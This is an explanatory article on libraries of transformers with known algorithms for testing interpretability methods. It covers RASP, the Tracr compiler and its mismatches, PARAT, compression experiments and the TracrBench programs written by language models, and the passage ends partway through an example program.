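# Libraries of transformers with known algorithms, built from RASP programs written by language models or learned in training

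## Why researchers build transformers with known algorithms, and how RASP describes them

A transformer is the type of neural network behind modern language models. Training adjusts its weights step by step until its outputs are good, but nobody chooses the algorithm that the finished network follows. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability study a network's weights and internal signals and propose an account of the algorithm it runs.

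These accounts are hard to check because researchers don't know what algorithm an ordinary trained network runs. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compares this to inventing a microscope lens without ever being able to point it at a familiar shape. One remedy is to use *ground-truth models*, networks whose algorithms researchers know because they built or constrained the networks to run them. A *library* is a collection of these models, each stored with the program it runs. Anyone can test a new interpretability method by applying it to a model from the library and comparing the resulting explanation with the program. Most of these programs are written in RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer.

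### The parts of a transformer

The input to a transformer is a sequence of *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols. The network turns each token and its position into a single vector, which starts the *residual stream* at that position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so later layers can use what earlier layers computed.

Two kinds of layer alternate. *Attention* layers move information between positions. Each attention layer contains one or more heads, and each head computes three vectors for every position: a query, a key and a value. The weight with which position *i* reads from position *j* depends on how well the query at *i* matches the key at *j*:

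$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights for each reading position add up to 1, and the head writes a weighted average of the values to that position. The full table of weights is the head's attention pattern. *MLP* layers (multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of feed-forward network) apply the same function at every position and have no access to other positions.

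A *circuit* is the set of components, with their connections, that carries out a given task.

### Circuits without an answer key

Before researchers built transformers with known algorithms, the closest they had to ground truth was circuits that people had worked out by hand. One much-studied circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, does this with 26 attention heads in seven classes. They tested the circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and reported that the results supported their explanation but also pointed to gaps in it.

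Later work has measured how large the gaps are. Circuits are usually tested for *faithfulness*, by replacing the signals outside the circuit with something uninformative and measuring how much of the model's behaviour remains. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to the 26-head circuit, using averages over other prompts as the replacement signals. The circuit scored 0.956, where 1 means that the model's average preference for the right name over the wrong one is fully intact. It gave the same answer as GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts that the model answers correctly, but made the same mistake on only 15.2% of the prompts where the model picks the wrong name. On fresh prompts, restoring some omitted heads at particular positions in the sentence raised the share of matching mistakes from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on the correct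 answers by 0.41 percentage points. The fresh set contained only 225 errors, so the percentages are rough, but much of what decides the model's answer clearly lies outside the published circuit.

The roles that researchers assign to single heads can be just as unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a head that earlier work had labelled a "previous-token" head in Pythia-160M, another small language model. Across 150 passages of ordinary text, the head gave its highest attention to the previous token in only 42% of cases. More generally, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that an analysis can find a real causal pathway and still miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. If a new method then disagrees with the hand-made circuit, researchers can't tell which of the two is wrong.

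Models with known circuits remove this ambiguity. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, released 86 such transformers, and Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used ten of them to test the faithfulness score itself. They replaced some of the connections in each model's known circuit with outside ones, keeping the size fixed, and checked whether the better circuit received the higher faithfulness score. They counted a circuit as better if it gave the model's own answers more often on held-out prompts. In one model, with zeros as the replacement signals, the worse circuit scored higher in 71.7% of the comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one. In those cases, the higher-scoring circuit matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average. If the reference circuit had been found by hand, a researcher who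 saw an alternative outscore it could reasonably have concluded that the published circuit was wrong.

Researchers need more than a handful of such models because results can vary widely between them. In the same experiment, when the replacement signals came from other prompts, the share of misranked pairs of altered circuits ranged from 0.7% in one of the ten models to 16.3% in another, so someone who had tested only the first would have called the score reliable. Comparing two methods also requires many models. Earlier evidence had left it unclear whether ACDC or node-level subnetwork probing was the better automatic circuit finder. Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC was better (p ≈ 0.0004) using a set of 16 compiled programs, each retrained into a more natural network.

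Methods that learn from examples need even more cases. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) aims to train a circuit finder on some models and apply it to others, but InterpBench had too few distinct cases for this. Published circuits are also few and well known, so an automated researcher built on a language model can score well on a famous one by recall. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the GPT-2 circuit, it listed heads and their roles from memory, without running any experiments. New models with unpublished programs would prevent this, but Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, note that writing the programs by hand is slow and difficult. This is partly because of the language the programs have to be written in.

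### The operations of RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed RASP as a computational model for transformers, similar to finite automata for recurrent networks, an older architecture that processes a sequence one token at a time. A RASP program defines only two kinds of function. Given an input of length *n*, an *s-op* (sequence operation) returns a sequence of *n* values, one for each position, and a *selector* returns an *n* × *n* matrix of true/false values.

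| Operation | Result | Example | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| tokens | the input itself | "hi" gives h, i | token embedding, at the start of the residual stream |
| indices | the position numbers, from 0 | "hi" gives 0, 1 | position embedding |
| elementwise map | one function applied to each value | indices + 1 on "hi" gives 1, 2 | MLP layer |
| map over two sequences | one function applied to the two values at each position | [1, 2, 3] + [4, 5, 6] gives [5, 7, 9] | MLP layer |
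| select | a matrix of which positions read from which | keys [0, 1, 2], queries [1, 2, 3] and "<" give the rows TFF, TTF, TTT | attention pattern |
| aggregate | the average of the selected values in each row | that matrix with [10, 20, 30] gives [10, 15, 20] | averaging step of an attention head |
| selector width | the number of selected positions in each row | "same token" on "hello" gives [1, 1, 2, 2, 1] | attention head followed by an MLP layer |

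Each row of a selector corresponds to a position that reads, and each column to a position it might read from. An entry is true when the chosen comparison holds between the column's key and the row's query. An attention head imitates a selector by giving all the selected pairs the same high score and all the others a strongly negative one, so the formula above splits the weight evenly among the selected positions. Because each entry depends on just two positions, a program cannot make whether position 4 reads from position 2 depend on the token at position 7, unless an earlier step has already copied that information to position 2 or 4.

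Aggregate always averages. If a row has a single true entry, the average is that one value, which is how RASP moves a value from one position to another. If a row has no true entries, the result is a default value, such as 0.

Attention computes averages rather than totals, so counting takes an extra step. Suppose every input starts with a special beginning-of-sequence token, and each position reads from this token as well as from the *w* positions its selector picks out. If the value is 1 at the special token and 0 everywhere else, the average is *x* = 1/(1 + *w*), and an MLP layer can recover the count as *w* = 1/*x* − 1. Weiss and colleagues show that the same method works without the special token, but needs a second selector.

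RASP has no loop whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot repeat them. Bubble sort, which keeps passing over a list until nothing is out of order, therefore has no direct translation. RASP does have an if/else operator, but it works by choosing a value at each position. For example, "the token if the index is even, otherwise a dash" turns "hello" into "h-l-o". Every input, whatever its length, goes through the same operations in the same order. This is one reason Thurnherr and Scheurer describe the language as unconventional to program in. It also lets a reader work out from a program's text how many layers and heads a transformer needs to run it.

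### Sorting three numbers

Sorting shows nearly all of these operations at work. The program has four lines:

```
below  = select(tokens, tokens, <)
place  = selector_width(below)
mover  = select(place, indices, ==)
output = aggregate(mover, tokens)
```

The idea is that a number's place in the sorted list equals the count of numbers smaller than it. Take the input [3, 1, 2]. The first line compares every number with every other, and the second counts the true entries in each row:

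| Reading position | 3 | 1 | 2 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| holds 3 | F | T | T | 2 |
| holds 1 | F | F | F | 0 |
| holds 2 | F | T | F | 1 |

The widths are [2, 0, 1], so, counting from 0, the 3 belongs in place 2, the 1 in place 0 and the 2 in place 1. Each position now stores where its number should go, but no number has moved yet.

The third line builds a selector with these targets as keys and the position numbers as queries. Each place in the output then reads from whichever position has that place as its target:

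| Output place | 3 (target 2) | 1 (target 0) | 2 (target 1) | Value read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | F | T | F | 1 |
| 1 | F | F | T | 2 |
| 2 | T | F | F | 3 |

Every row has exactly one true entry, so the averaging in the last line copies one number into each place and the output is [1, 2, 3]. In a transformer, one attention head and one MLP layer do the counting, and a head in the next layer moves the numbers. The program relies on attention that reads in both directions, because the first position's number has to be compared with the numbers after it. Most language models let a position read only from itself and earlier positions.

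The program fails when a number occurs twice. On [2, 4, 1, 2] the widths are [1, 3, 0, 1], because only the 1 is smaller than 2. Both 2s go to place 1, and no number goes to place 2. The output at place 1 happens to be right, because the average of 2 and 2 is 2, but place 2 receives the default value.

Weiss and colleagues break the tie inside the selector by having each position also count any equal number that stands earlier in the list. This selector joins two comparisons with "or", which the Tracr compiler does not support in general. The program library that DeepMind (2022) wrote for the compiler instead adds a small fraction of each number's index to the number. With a maximum length of 5, the fraction is one fifth, and the keys for comparison become [2.0, 4.2, 1.4, 2.6]. These keys are all different, so their widths, [1, 3, 0, 2], give each number its own place. The last line still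 moves the original numbers, so the output is [1, 2, 2, 4].

The repair works for whole numbers because the added fraction stays below 1, so it can't lift a smaller number past a larger one, but it can fail for numbers less than 1 apart. For example, adding the same fifths to the list [2.1, 2.0] gives the keys 2.1 and 2.2, which put the list in the wrong order.

### From a program to a network

A network trained on a task may not use the same algorithm as a correct program for that task. Weiss and colleagues' four-line sorting program requires two layers, but one-layer transformers they trained to sort reached 99.0% accuracy on average, with nearly uniform attention patterns. These networks probably used something like a bucket sort. With a fixed alphabet of 100 symbols, a single head that attends to every position can count how often each symbol occurs, and each position can work out from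 the counts which symbol belongs there. A ground-truth model therefore needs some guarantee that the network implements the program, and there are two main ways to get one.

One way is to write the program and compile it. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, which calculates a transformer's weights directly from a RASP program, without training. Tracr accepts only part of the RASP language. In the example from DeepMind's guide to Tracr, three lines of RASP and a helper function for the length of the input compile into a transformer that turns 1, 2, 3 into 3, 2, 1.

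The other way is to train a network under constraints that ensure it can be converted into a program, as Friedman, Wettig and Chen did in 2023 with their Transformer Programs. According to Kwon and Rager's *RASP* (2024), the constraints force each part of the network to follow a discrete rule, so the trained weights convert directly into code. Researchers who use a compiler choose the library's algorithms in advance, whereas those who use constrained training choose the task and the constraints, then read the code to find out which algorithm the network learned.

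## Tracr: turning a RASP program into weights, and why some programs fail

A compiled model can serve as an answer key only if the compiler has translated the program correctly. Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for every task in Weiss and colleagues' paper, after rewriting a few of them to suit Tracr. But Tracr rejects some valid RASP programs and compiles others into networks whose outputs differ from the program's. Most of these failures come from the way Tracr stores variables and builds layers.

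### The six steps of compilation

Lindner and colleagues' main example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The user gives Tracr the program, a vocabulary of every token the input may contain, and a maximum input length. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b, c and x, and the maximum length is 5.

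Tracr first traces the program to build a graph. Each operation becomes a node, with arrows to the nodes that use its result. In this program, arrows run from tokens to is_x, from indices to prevs, and from both is_x and prevs to frac_prevs.

The compiler then lists every value that each s-op could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the length are both finite. The list for tokens is the vocabulary, and the list for indices is 0 to 4. For an elementwise operation, Tracr applies the function to every value on the input's list, so is_x can be 0 or 1. For an operation on two sequences, it applies the function to every pair of values. For a selector width, it lists every whole number from 0 to the maximum length. These lists can include values that never occur when the program runs.

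In the third step, Tracr translates each operation separately into a piece of a transformer. Here is_x becomes an MLP block, and prevs and frac_prevs together become an attention head. The head for frac_prevs gives a score of 1 to each pair of positions that prevs selects, ½ to the beginning-of-sequence token, and 0 to all other pairs. Tracr multiplies the scores by 100 before the exponential in the attention formula. A selected position then has e⁵⁰ times the weight of the beginning-of-sequence token, so the head averages almost exactly over the selected positions.

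When a selector picks out nothing, the special token has the highest score and receives all the attention, so the result is the default value. Without this token, every position would score 0 and the head would average over the entire input, as though the program had selected everything. For selector width, Tracr gives the special token a score of 1 so that every position always attends to it, as the counting method requires.

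The fourth step assigns the pieces to layers. The first layer must be an attention layer, and each piece must come after the ones it depends on. Since frac_prevs depends on is_x, the MLP block for is_x goes into the first MLP layer and the head for frac_prevs goes into the second attention layer. The first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing. Tracr assigns layers using simple rules based on the longest path from the input to each node. The order is always correct, but the model sometimes has more layers than necessary.

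Next, Tracr builds the residual stream by giving each variable its own dimensions, which no other variable uses in any layer. The published model for this program has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including a constant 1 that the layers use for arithmetic, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs.

Up to this point, Tracr works in an intermediate language called Craft, in which every dimension has a name. The last step turns the Craft model into ordinary weight matrices. The result is a standard transformer except that it has no layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most transformers apply between layers. On the input x, a, c, x, the two computed dimensions contain:

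| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x, after the first MLP layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs, after the second attention layer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Because each dimension has a name, a researcher can look up where the model stores any variable and which layer writes it.

### What a variable costs

Tracr stores each variable as either categorical or numerical. A *categorical* variable has one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the rest. A *numerical* variable has a single dimension, and the value in that dimension is the number itself. S-ops are categorical unless the programmer specifies otherwise, and tokens and indices are always categorical.

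A selector's keys and queries must both be categorical, because Tracr writes the comparison into the attention weights as a table with an entry for every combination of key value and query value. This table can express any true/false rule about two values, but it grows with the number of values the keys and queries can take.

MLP layers also use tables. To combine two categorical variables, Tracr builds a layer with one hidden unit for each pair of values, then connects each unit to the correct output. Two variables with ten values each need 100 entries. A program that adds two position numbers needs *n*² entries for a maximum length of *n*. Each entry connects to dimensions whose number also grows with *n*, so the number of weights grows with *n*³:

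| Maximum length | Dimensions for the two inputs | Table entries | Dimensions for the sum | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 19 | 3,900 |
| 100 | 200 | 10,000 | 199 | 3.99 million |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 million | 1,999 | about 4 billion |

These figures count only the weights between the table and the three variables involved. The full matrices are larger because they span the whole residual stream and contain zeros for every unrelated variable.

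A table that combines a token with its position needs an entry for every possible pair, so 50,000 tokens and 1,000 positions would take 50 million entries. The sorting program that handles duplicates makes this kind of combination when it adds a fraction of the index to each number. It then uses the sum in a selector, so the sum must be categorical too, with a dimension for each distinct value. Functions of three variables need two tables in a row. If each variable has ten values and the first table keeps all 100 pairs of the first two distinct, the second table needs 1,000 entries.

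Numerical variables avoid most of this overhead, but programs can do less with them. They cannot serve as keys or queries, and although Tracr can add or subtract two of them without a table, it can't multiply them. A program for checking brackets uses subtraction to compare the fractions of opening and closing brackets so far. Its compiled model has the same number of layers as the one for "x" tokens, because it computes the two fractions in parallel.

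Averaging is more limited in Tracr than in RASP. A head can average a numerical variable only if its values are all 0 or 1, like those of is_x. To average the numbers 1, 2 and 3, a programmer could compute the fraction of positions that hold each number, multiply each fraction by its number and add the results. This takes a separate head for each possible number.

### Programs that Tracr rejects

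Some operations are valid RASP but have no translation in Tracr. Thurnherr and Scheurer warn about two of them in the instructions they give to language models that write RASP programs. One is `rasp.Full`, which fills a sequence with a constant. The other is a default value other than None in an aggregate:

```
rasp.Full(3)                                  # does not compile
rasp.Map(lambda x: 3, rasp.indices)           # same values, compiles

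rasp.Aggregate(sel, rasp.tokens, default=0)   # does not compile
rasp.Aggregate(sel, rasp.tokens)              # default is None, compiles
```

The rule about defaults follows from how the special token works. When a selector picks out nothing, the head reads from that token, which contributes only zeros. For a numerical variable, this gives the number 0, so 0 is the only default Tracr allows. For a categorical variable, it means no value dimension is active, which corresponds to None.

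Tracr also rejects most programs that join selectors with "and" or "or". The simplest way to join two comparisons is to add their scores, which gives a position 2 if both hold, 1 if one holds and 0 if neither does. This works for "and", because attention goes to the positions with the highest score, and a special token with a score of 1½ receives the attention in rows where no position reaches 2. It fails for "or", which should give equal attention to positions with scores of 1 and 2. After Tracr multiplies the scores by 100, a position with a score of 2 has e¹⁰⁰ times the weight of a position with a score of 1.

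Lindner and colleagues prove that no other choice of scores solves this for two general comparisons on separate variables. If both comparisons use the same keys and the same queries, the programmer can write them as one rule. Otherwise, the program can combine the variables into pairs and then compare the pairs, but this requires the large tables described above. Tracr could do this automatically, but Lindner and colleagues decided against it, partly because each selector would no longer correspond to exactly one attention head. With that correspondence, researchers who use the model as ground truth know which head carries out which line of the program.

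Other errors arise because Tracr tries values that the program never produces. This program divides each token by the length of the input:

```
all_true = rasp.Select(rasp.tokens, rasp.tokens, rasp.Comparison.TRUE)
length   = rasp.SelectorWidth(all_true)
scaled   = rasp.SequenceMap(lambda x, y: x / y, rasp.tokens, length)
```

The length of a real input is never 0, so the program runs without error. But the compiler's list of values for any selector width starts at 0, so the compiler tries to divide by 0. When Tracr meets an arithmetic error while listing values, it logs a warning and leaves that result out. Thurnherr and Scheurer nevertheless give division by zero as an example of an error that appears only during compilation. A programmer can avoid the problem by making the function return a harmless value when y is 0.

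### Programs that compile into the wrong model

For a library, the worst failures are those that produce no error, because the stored program then describes a different algorithm from the one in the network. The GitHub user langosco (2023), in *RASP validator fails for some programs*, reported a program that computes a running total. It averages the tokens so far and multiplies by how many there are:

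```
so_far = select(indices, indices, <=)
mean   = aggregate(so_far, tokens)
total  = mean * (indices + 1)
```

On the input 3, 2, 1, 1 the program returns 3, 5, 6, 7, but the compiled model returns 3, 4, 3, 4 because `tokens` is categorical. At the second position, the average of 3 and 2 should be 2.5, but the head averages the two sets of dimensions and produces half a 3 and half a 2. The lookup table in the next layer has no entry for this mixture. The wrong outputs are 2 × 2, 1 × 3 and 1 × 4, as if the model had picked one of the averaged tokens each time and multiplied it by the position.

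Tracr's validator runs two sets of checks for such problems. The compiler always runs the first set, which covers only the code. These checks catch numerical keys or queries, forbidden defaults, an aggregate whose input and output use different encodings, and operations on two sequences with the wrong kind of variable. They don't check for `rasp.Full`, so that error appears later in compilation.

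The user has to run the second set of checks separately, on a sample input. They flag a categorical aggregate that returns a value not among those it read, and a numerical aggregate that reads anything other than 0 or 1. Whether they catch a faulty average depends on the sample. For example, suppose a program gives every position the average of the whole input. On 1, 2, 3, 4 the average is 2.5, which is not in the input, so the validator reports a problem. The same program passes on 1, 2, 3 because the average, 2, is in the input.

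The validator originally missed the running total as well, and a maintainer fixed it after the report. In January 2024, langosco posted another program that it missed:

```
pointer = select(indices, tokens, ==)
once    = aggregate(pointer, indices)
twice   = aggregate(pointer, once)
```

Each token here gives the position to read from. On the input 1, 2, 3, 4, the last token points past the end of the sequence, so the program returns 2, 3, None, None. The compiled model returns 2, 3, 0, 1, probably because the output step picks the value whose dimension is largest and so always outputs some value, even where the program returns None. The validator accepts None, and Tracr's own tests skip positions where the expected answer is None. The mismatch doesn't matter if nobody uses those positions, but a researcher who compares every output would count two errors.

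Mismatches can also occur because Tracr's MLP layers only approximate functions of numerical variables. Their accuracy depends on the `mlp_exactness` setting, which defaults to 100. One of the other faulty programs that langosco linked to compiled correctly at 120, although Tracr's documentation recommends values between 1 and 100 because larger ones can cause numerical problems. Raising the setting did not fix the running total or the pointer program.

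Another gap is that the code's lists of possible values omit some averages, although Lindner and colleagues describe each list as containing at least every value that can occur. For a variable that is 0 or 1, the code lists 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, but not fractions such as 2/3. This doesn't affect the program for "x" tokens, which outputs the fraction directly. But suppose a later step tests whether the fraction exceeds 0.6. On the input x, x, a, the fraction at the last position is 2/3, so the correct output there is yes. An MLP layer built from the list has to treat 2/3 as either 1/2 or 1, and if it uses 1/2, the closer one, the model outputs no.

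A program's output can also change when it is compiled with *causal* attention, which most language models use and which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The usual program for computing an input's length then counts only the tokens so far, so on "hello" it gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 instead of 5 at every position. Tracr can run the RASP code under the same restriction, so a researcher can see the difference before compiling.

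The validator can miss all of these problems, so the safest check is to run the compiled model and the program on many inputs and compare the results, as Thurnherr and Scheurer did with 1,000 inputs per program. Fixes to Tracr itself now seem unlikely. According to a notice on the page with langosco's report, the owner archived the repository on April 10, 2025, which made it read-only, so anyone who wants to repair the compiler has to work on a copy.

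### A SAT solver that was impractical in Tracr

Most of the programs so far are a few lines long. In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) tried to use Tracr for something much larger. They had designed a transformer that solves 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. The transformer writes out its search one token at a time, making assumptions, drawing conclusions, and backtracking when it reaches a contradiction. The design needs only seven layers with five heads each.

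They first tried to implement the design in Tracr and ran into two kinds of problems. The design stores each clause of the formula as a vector with an entry for every variable and its negation, but a Tracr variable must be either a single number or one choice from a list. Many of the design's heads also compare several variables at once, but a Tracr selector accepts only one s-op as the key and one as the query.

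The other difficulty was size, because the solver keeps track of many positions in its own output, and Tracr needs a dimension for every possible position each time it stores one. Operations on two positions need the *n*³ weights described above. For ten logical variables, the search can take up to 20,480 steps. Most formulas need far fewer, at most about 140 according to an equation that Pan and colleagues fitted to their experiments. But even with 140 positions, a single table for adding two position numbers would take about 11 million weights.

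Pan and colleagues therefore wrote their own tool, PARAT, which compiles code in the style of the Python library NumPy. Its variables can be vectors of any size, and it stores a position as a single number. To find the position *j* that equals a target *i*, a head uses the query (*i*², *i*, 1) and the key (−1, 2*j*, −*j*²), which gives the score

$$-i^2 + 2ij - j^2 = -(i-j)^2$$

The score is 0 when the positions match and −1 or lower when they don't. After the tool multiplies the scores by a large constant, nearly all the attention goes to the matching position. This takes three dimensions at any length, while Tracr's method takes *n*. The MLP layers in PARAT can also multiply two numbers directly, so they can compute the squares without a table.

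The finished model solved the random 3-SAT formulas that Pan and colleagues tested it on. They don't present PARAT as a replacement for Tracr, which they consider simpler and easier to interpret for standard sequence operations. PARAT's generality makes its models harder to interpret, because a vector that holds a whole clause is harder to read than a set of dimensions with one named value each. *ALTA*, another compiler inspired by RASP and Tracr, adds loops.

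### Compressing a compiled model

Tracr's models are easy to read because they keep features in separate dimensions, which ordinary networks rarely do. Researchers think ordinary networks use *superposition*, storing more features than they have dimensions, in directions that overlap. Lindner and colleagues tested whether they could make a compiled model do the same while still running the original program.

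They took a compiled model with *D* dimensions in its residual stream and added a single matrix *W* that squeezes the stream into *d* dimensions. Every layer writes to the smaller stream through *W* and reads from it through the transpose of *W*. They froze all the other weights and trained only *W*, by minimising the sum of two errors:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(W,x) + \sum_i \big(h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

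The first term measures how far the compressed model's final output is from the original's. The second compares the output of each layer *i* in the original model, *h*ᵢ, with the output of the same layer in the compressed model, to encourage the compressed model to follow the same intermediate steps. Each run took between one and four hours on two processor cores.

The model for the fraction of "x" tokens shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss of performance. To see what the matrix had learned, Lindner and colleagues examined a version with 8 dimensions. The input dimension for "x" and the two computed variables, is_x and frac_prevs, mostly kept separate directions. The dimensions for a, b and c disappeared because the program does not need to distinguish these tokens. The position numbers had overlapping directions, as earlier work on superposition would predict for features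 that never occur together.

They also found that the directions for is_x and for the input token "x" partly overlapped, probably because the two variables carry nearly the same information. The earlier work had not covered this overlap. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method that keeps the directions with the most variation, did not separate necessary variables from unnecessary ones in this way.

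The compressed model for sorting lists without duplicates was almost perfectly accurate, but its layers did not produce the same outputs as the original compiled model's. The cosine similarity between the outputs, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, stayed around 0.8. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable that holds each number's target position. The compiled model stores it as a categorical variable, whereas the compressed model appeared to store it as a number along a single dimension.

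The compressed network therefore still sorted, but its internal variables no longer matched the compiler's labels. The mismatch arose even though only one matrix was free to change and the training penalised every departure from the original layers. A researcher who used those labels to grade an interpretability method could mark a correct explanation as wrong. Accuracy on the task is thus not enough to show that a more realistic version of a compiled model still follows its program. Lindner and colleagues did not add compression to the compiler, and DeepMind's repository does not include the code for the experiment.

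## TracrBench: language models writing the programs

Writing the programs is the slow part of building a large library, so Thurnherr and Scheurer tried to have language models write them. They presented their library, TracrBench, at a 2024 workshop of the machine learning conference ICML. It contains 121 RASP programs and the transformer weights Tracr produced from them.

### Who wrote the programs

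Thurnherr and Scheurer used language models first to help build the library and later to measure how well models could write RASP. For the library, a GPT-4 model attempted the programs and got 49 right. People wrote the other 72 by hand, about 60% of the total. For the later test, Thurnherr and Scheurer gave newer models 101 tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo got 57 right.

The test probably had 101 tasks because the other 20 programs served as examples in the prompt, where a model could have copied them. The published list of 101 tasks leaves out the maximum and the length of a sequence, and programs for both appear in the prompt.

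The two results are easy to confuse. The abstract goes straight from GPT-4-turbo's 57 successes to the need to write the remaining programs by hand, which makes it sound as if people wrote 44. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes the whole library as generated by GPT-4. The TracrBench figure to cite as evidence that language models can build such libraries is 49 out of 121.

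For an interpretability researcher, who wrote a program matters less than which task it performs, because Tracr compiles all programs the same way. The choice of task also affects later work, since Gupta and colleagues trained 59 of the InterpBench models on TracrBench programs.

### Small tasks on short lists

Each task has a name, a short description and usually an example. One task is to find the parity of each index, so that [5, 5, 5, 5] becomes [0, 1, 0, 1]. Most of the others are just as small, such as squaring each number, rotating the list by one place, sorting it, or checking whether it is a palindrome. None of the 101 descriptions involves words, brackets or grammar.

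Several constraints favour tasks like these. RASP programs run a fixed number of operations, and Tracr's tables grow quickly with the number of possible values. An automatic check needs a single correct output for each input, and a person has to write any program that the language model fails to write.

The output must also be as long as the input, so a program that answers a yes/no question about the whole list must repeat the answer at every position. For the same reason, the program that inserts a zero after each element drops the second half of the list.

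The duplicates task shows how a small change in the definition can make a program much easier to compile. Removing duplicates usually means keeping the first copy of each element. The TracrBench version replaces every copy of a repeated element with 0, including the first, so [1, 2, 1, 3] becomes [0, 2, 0, 3]. A program can do this with one selector by counting how many tokens equal each token. To keep the first copy, it would have to check whether an equal token appears earlier in the list. This check combines a comparison of tokens with a comparison of positions, and Tracr rejects most such combinations.

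The library also has fewer distinct algorithms than tasks. "Position" and "set to index" both replace each element with its position. "Count frequency", "count occurrences" and "histogram" all seem to count how often each element occurs. Two tasks are to find the median, and two others are to set numbers below a threshold to zero, with a default threshold of 3 in one and 2 in the other.

### Half of the tasks need no attention

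The descriptions also show which tasks need attention at all. A task needs none if the output at each position depends only on the token and index at that position. It needs attention if the output depends on a token elsewhere or on the length of the input, because no position has that information at the start. Applied to the 101 descriptions, this rule gives the following counts:

| What the output at a position depends on | Tasks | Examples |
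|---|---|---|
| its own token | 42 | absolute value, sine, prime check |
| its own index, with or without its token | 8 | index parity, zero at every third place |
| its own token and index, and the length of the input | 4 | divide by length, double the first half |
| a few tokens at places fixed by index and length | 24 | rotate left, swap first and last, sum with next |
| tokens across the whole input | 21 | sort, median, palindrome check |
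| unclear from the description | 2 | divisibility check, alternate elements with indices |

The first two rows contain 50 tasks, or 52 if both unclear tasks belong there, so about half of the tasks need no attention. The divisibility check is unclear because it may apply to each number separately or to the whole list. The task that "alternates elements with their indices" is unclear because it may or may not require elements to move.

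The 42 tasks in the first row require *elementwise programs*, which change each token independently. Each task needs only one map, which Tracr turns into a single MLP block. The attention layer before that block does nothing. The correct circuit runs from the token embedding through the MLP block to the output.

A circuit finder that ignored attention could therefore do very well on half of these tasks. Averaging over all of them would hide this weakness, so it makes sense to report separate scores for programs that need attention and programs that don't.

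### A prime check with no division in it

Elementwise programs can look more complicated than the networks they produce. Thurnherr and Scheurer print their prime check as an example of a program in which most lines have nothing to do with RASP. With shorter names, it is:

```
def is_prime(n):
    for d in range(2, int(n / 2)):
        if n % d == 0:
            return 0
    return 1

program = rasp.Map(is_prime, rasp.tokens)
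```

The function tries one divisor after another, in a loop whose length depends on the input. RASP has no such loop, but this one is ordinary Python inside a single map. Tracr runs the function during compilation, once for every token in the vocabulary, and stores the results as a table. For the tokens 0 to 9, the table is:

| Token | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
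| Output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The compiled network looks up its answer in this table and does no division. If an interpretability method returned a lookup table, that result would be correct, even though the stored program describes trial division. For code inside a map, the ground truth is the function's results on the vocabulary, and any function with the same results would produce an equivalent network. For example, if all the tokens are non-negative whole numbers, "identity", "absolute value" and "round" are the same function.

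The table also shows that the program wrongly counts 0, 1 and 4 as prime. Python's `range` excludes its upper limit, so for 4 the loop would run from 2 up to but not including 2, and it never tests the divisor 2. The program classifies all larger composite numbers correctly. With a vocabulary of 1 to 5, the compiled model would output 1 for every token, whether or not the number is prime.

A model with this mistake is still usable as ground truth, because it does what its program does. But a researcher who graded explanations against the task's name would mark a correct explanation as wrong.

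### The prompt

Language models in 2024 had probably been trained on very little RASP, so Thurnherr and Scheurer explain the language from the beginning in their prompt. They first describe the task, then the main operations of RASP, showing what each returns on a short list. They then include the most important parts of the Python file that defines RASP and up to 20 example programs.

In its answer, the model then has to restate the task with a new example of its own, plan the program, check the plan, and write the code. The check covers whether the plan will work and whether the model has used each function correctly. The model also has to look up the permitted parameters of every function it uses, presumably because models tended to invent them.

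Other instructions cover the compiler's limits on `rasp.Full` and default values. To use a helper function from the examples, such as the one for length, the model has to copy the function's code into its answer.

#### The faulty maximum program

To show what a good answer looks like, the prompt includes a complete one, for a program that puts the largest number at every position. In the short notation for RASP, the code is:

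```
at_most = select(tokens, tokens, <=)
count   = selector_width(at_most)
length  = map(len, tokens)
top     = select(count, length, ==)
output  = aggregate(top, tokens)
```

The idea is sound. For each number, the program counts how many numbers in the list are no larger than it. In the prompt's example, [1, 2, 6, −2, 1], the counts are [3, 4, 5, 1, 3]. Only the largest number, 6, has a count equal to the length of the list, 5, so every position should read the 6.

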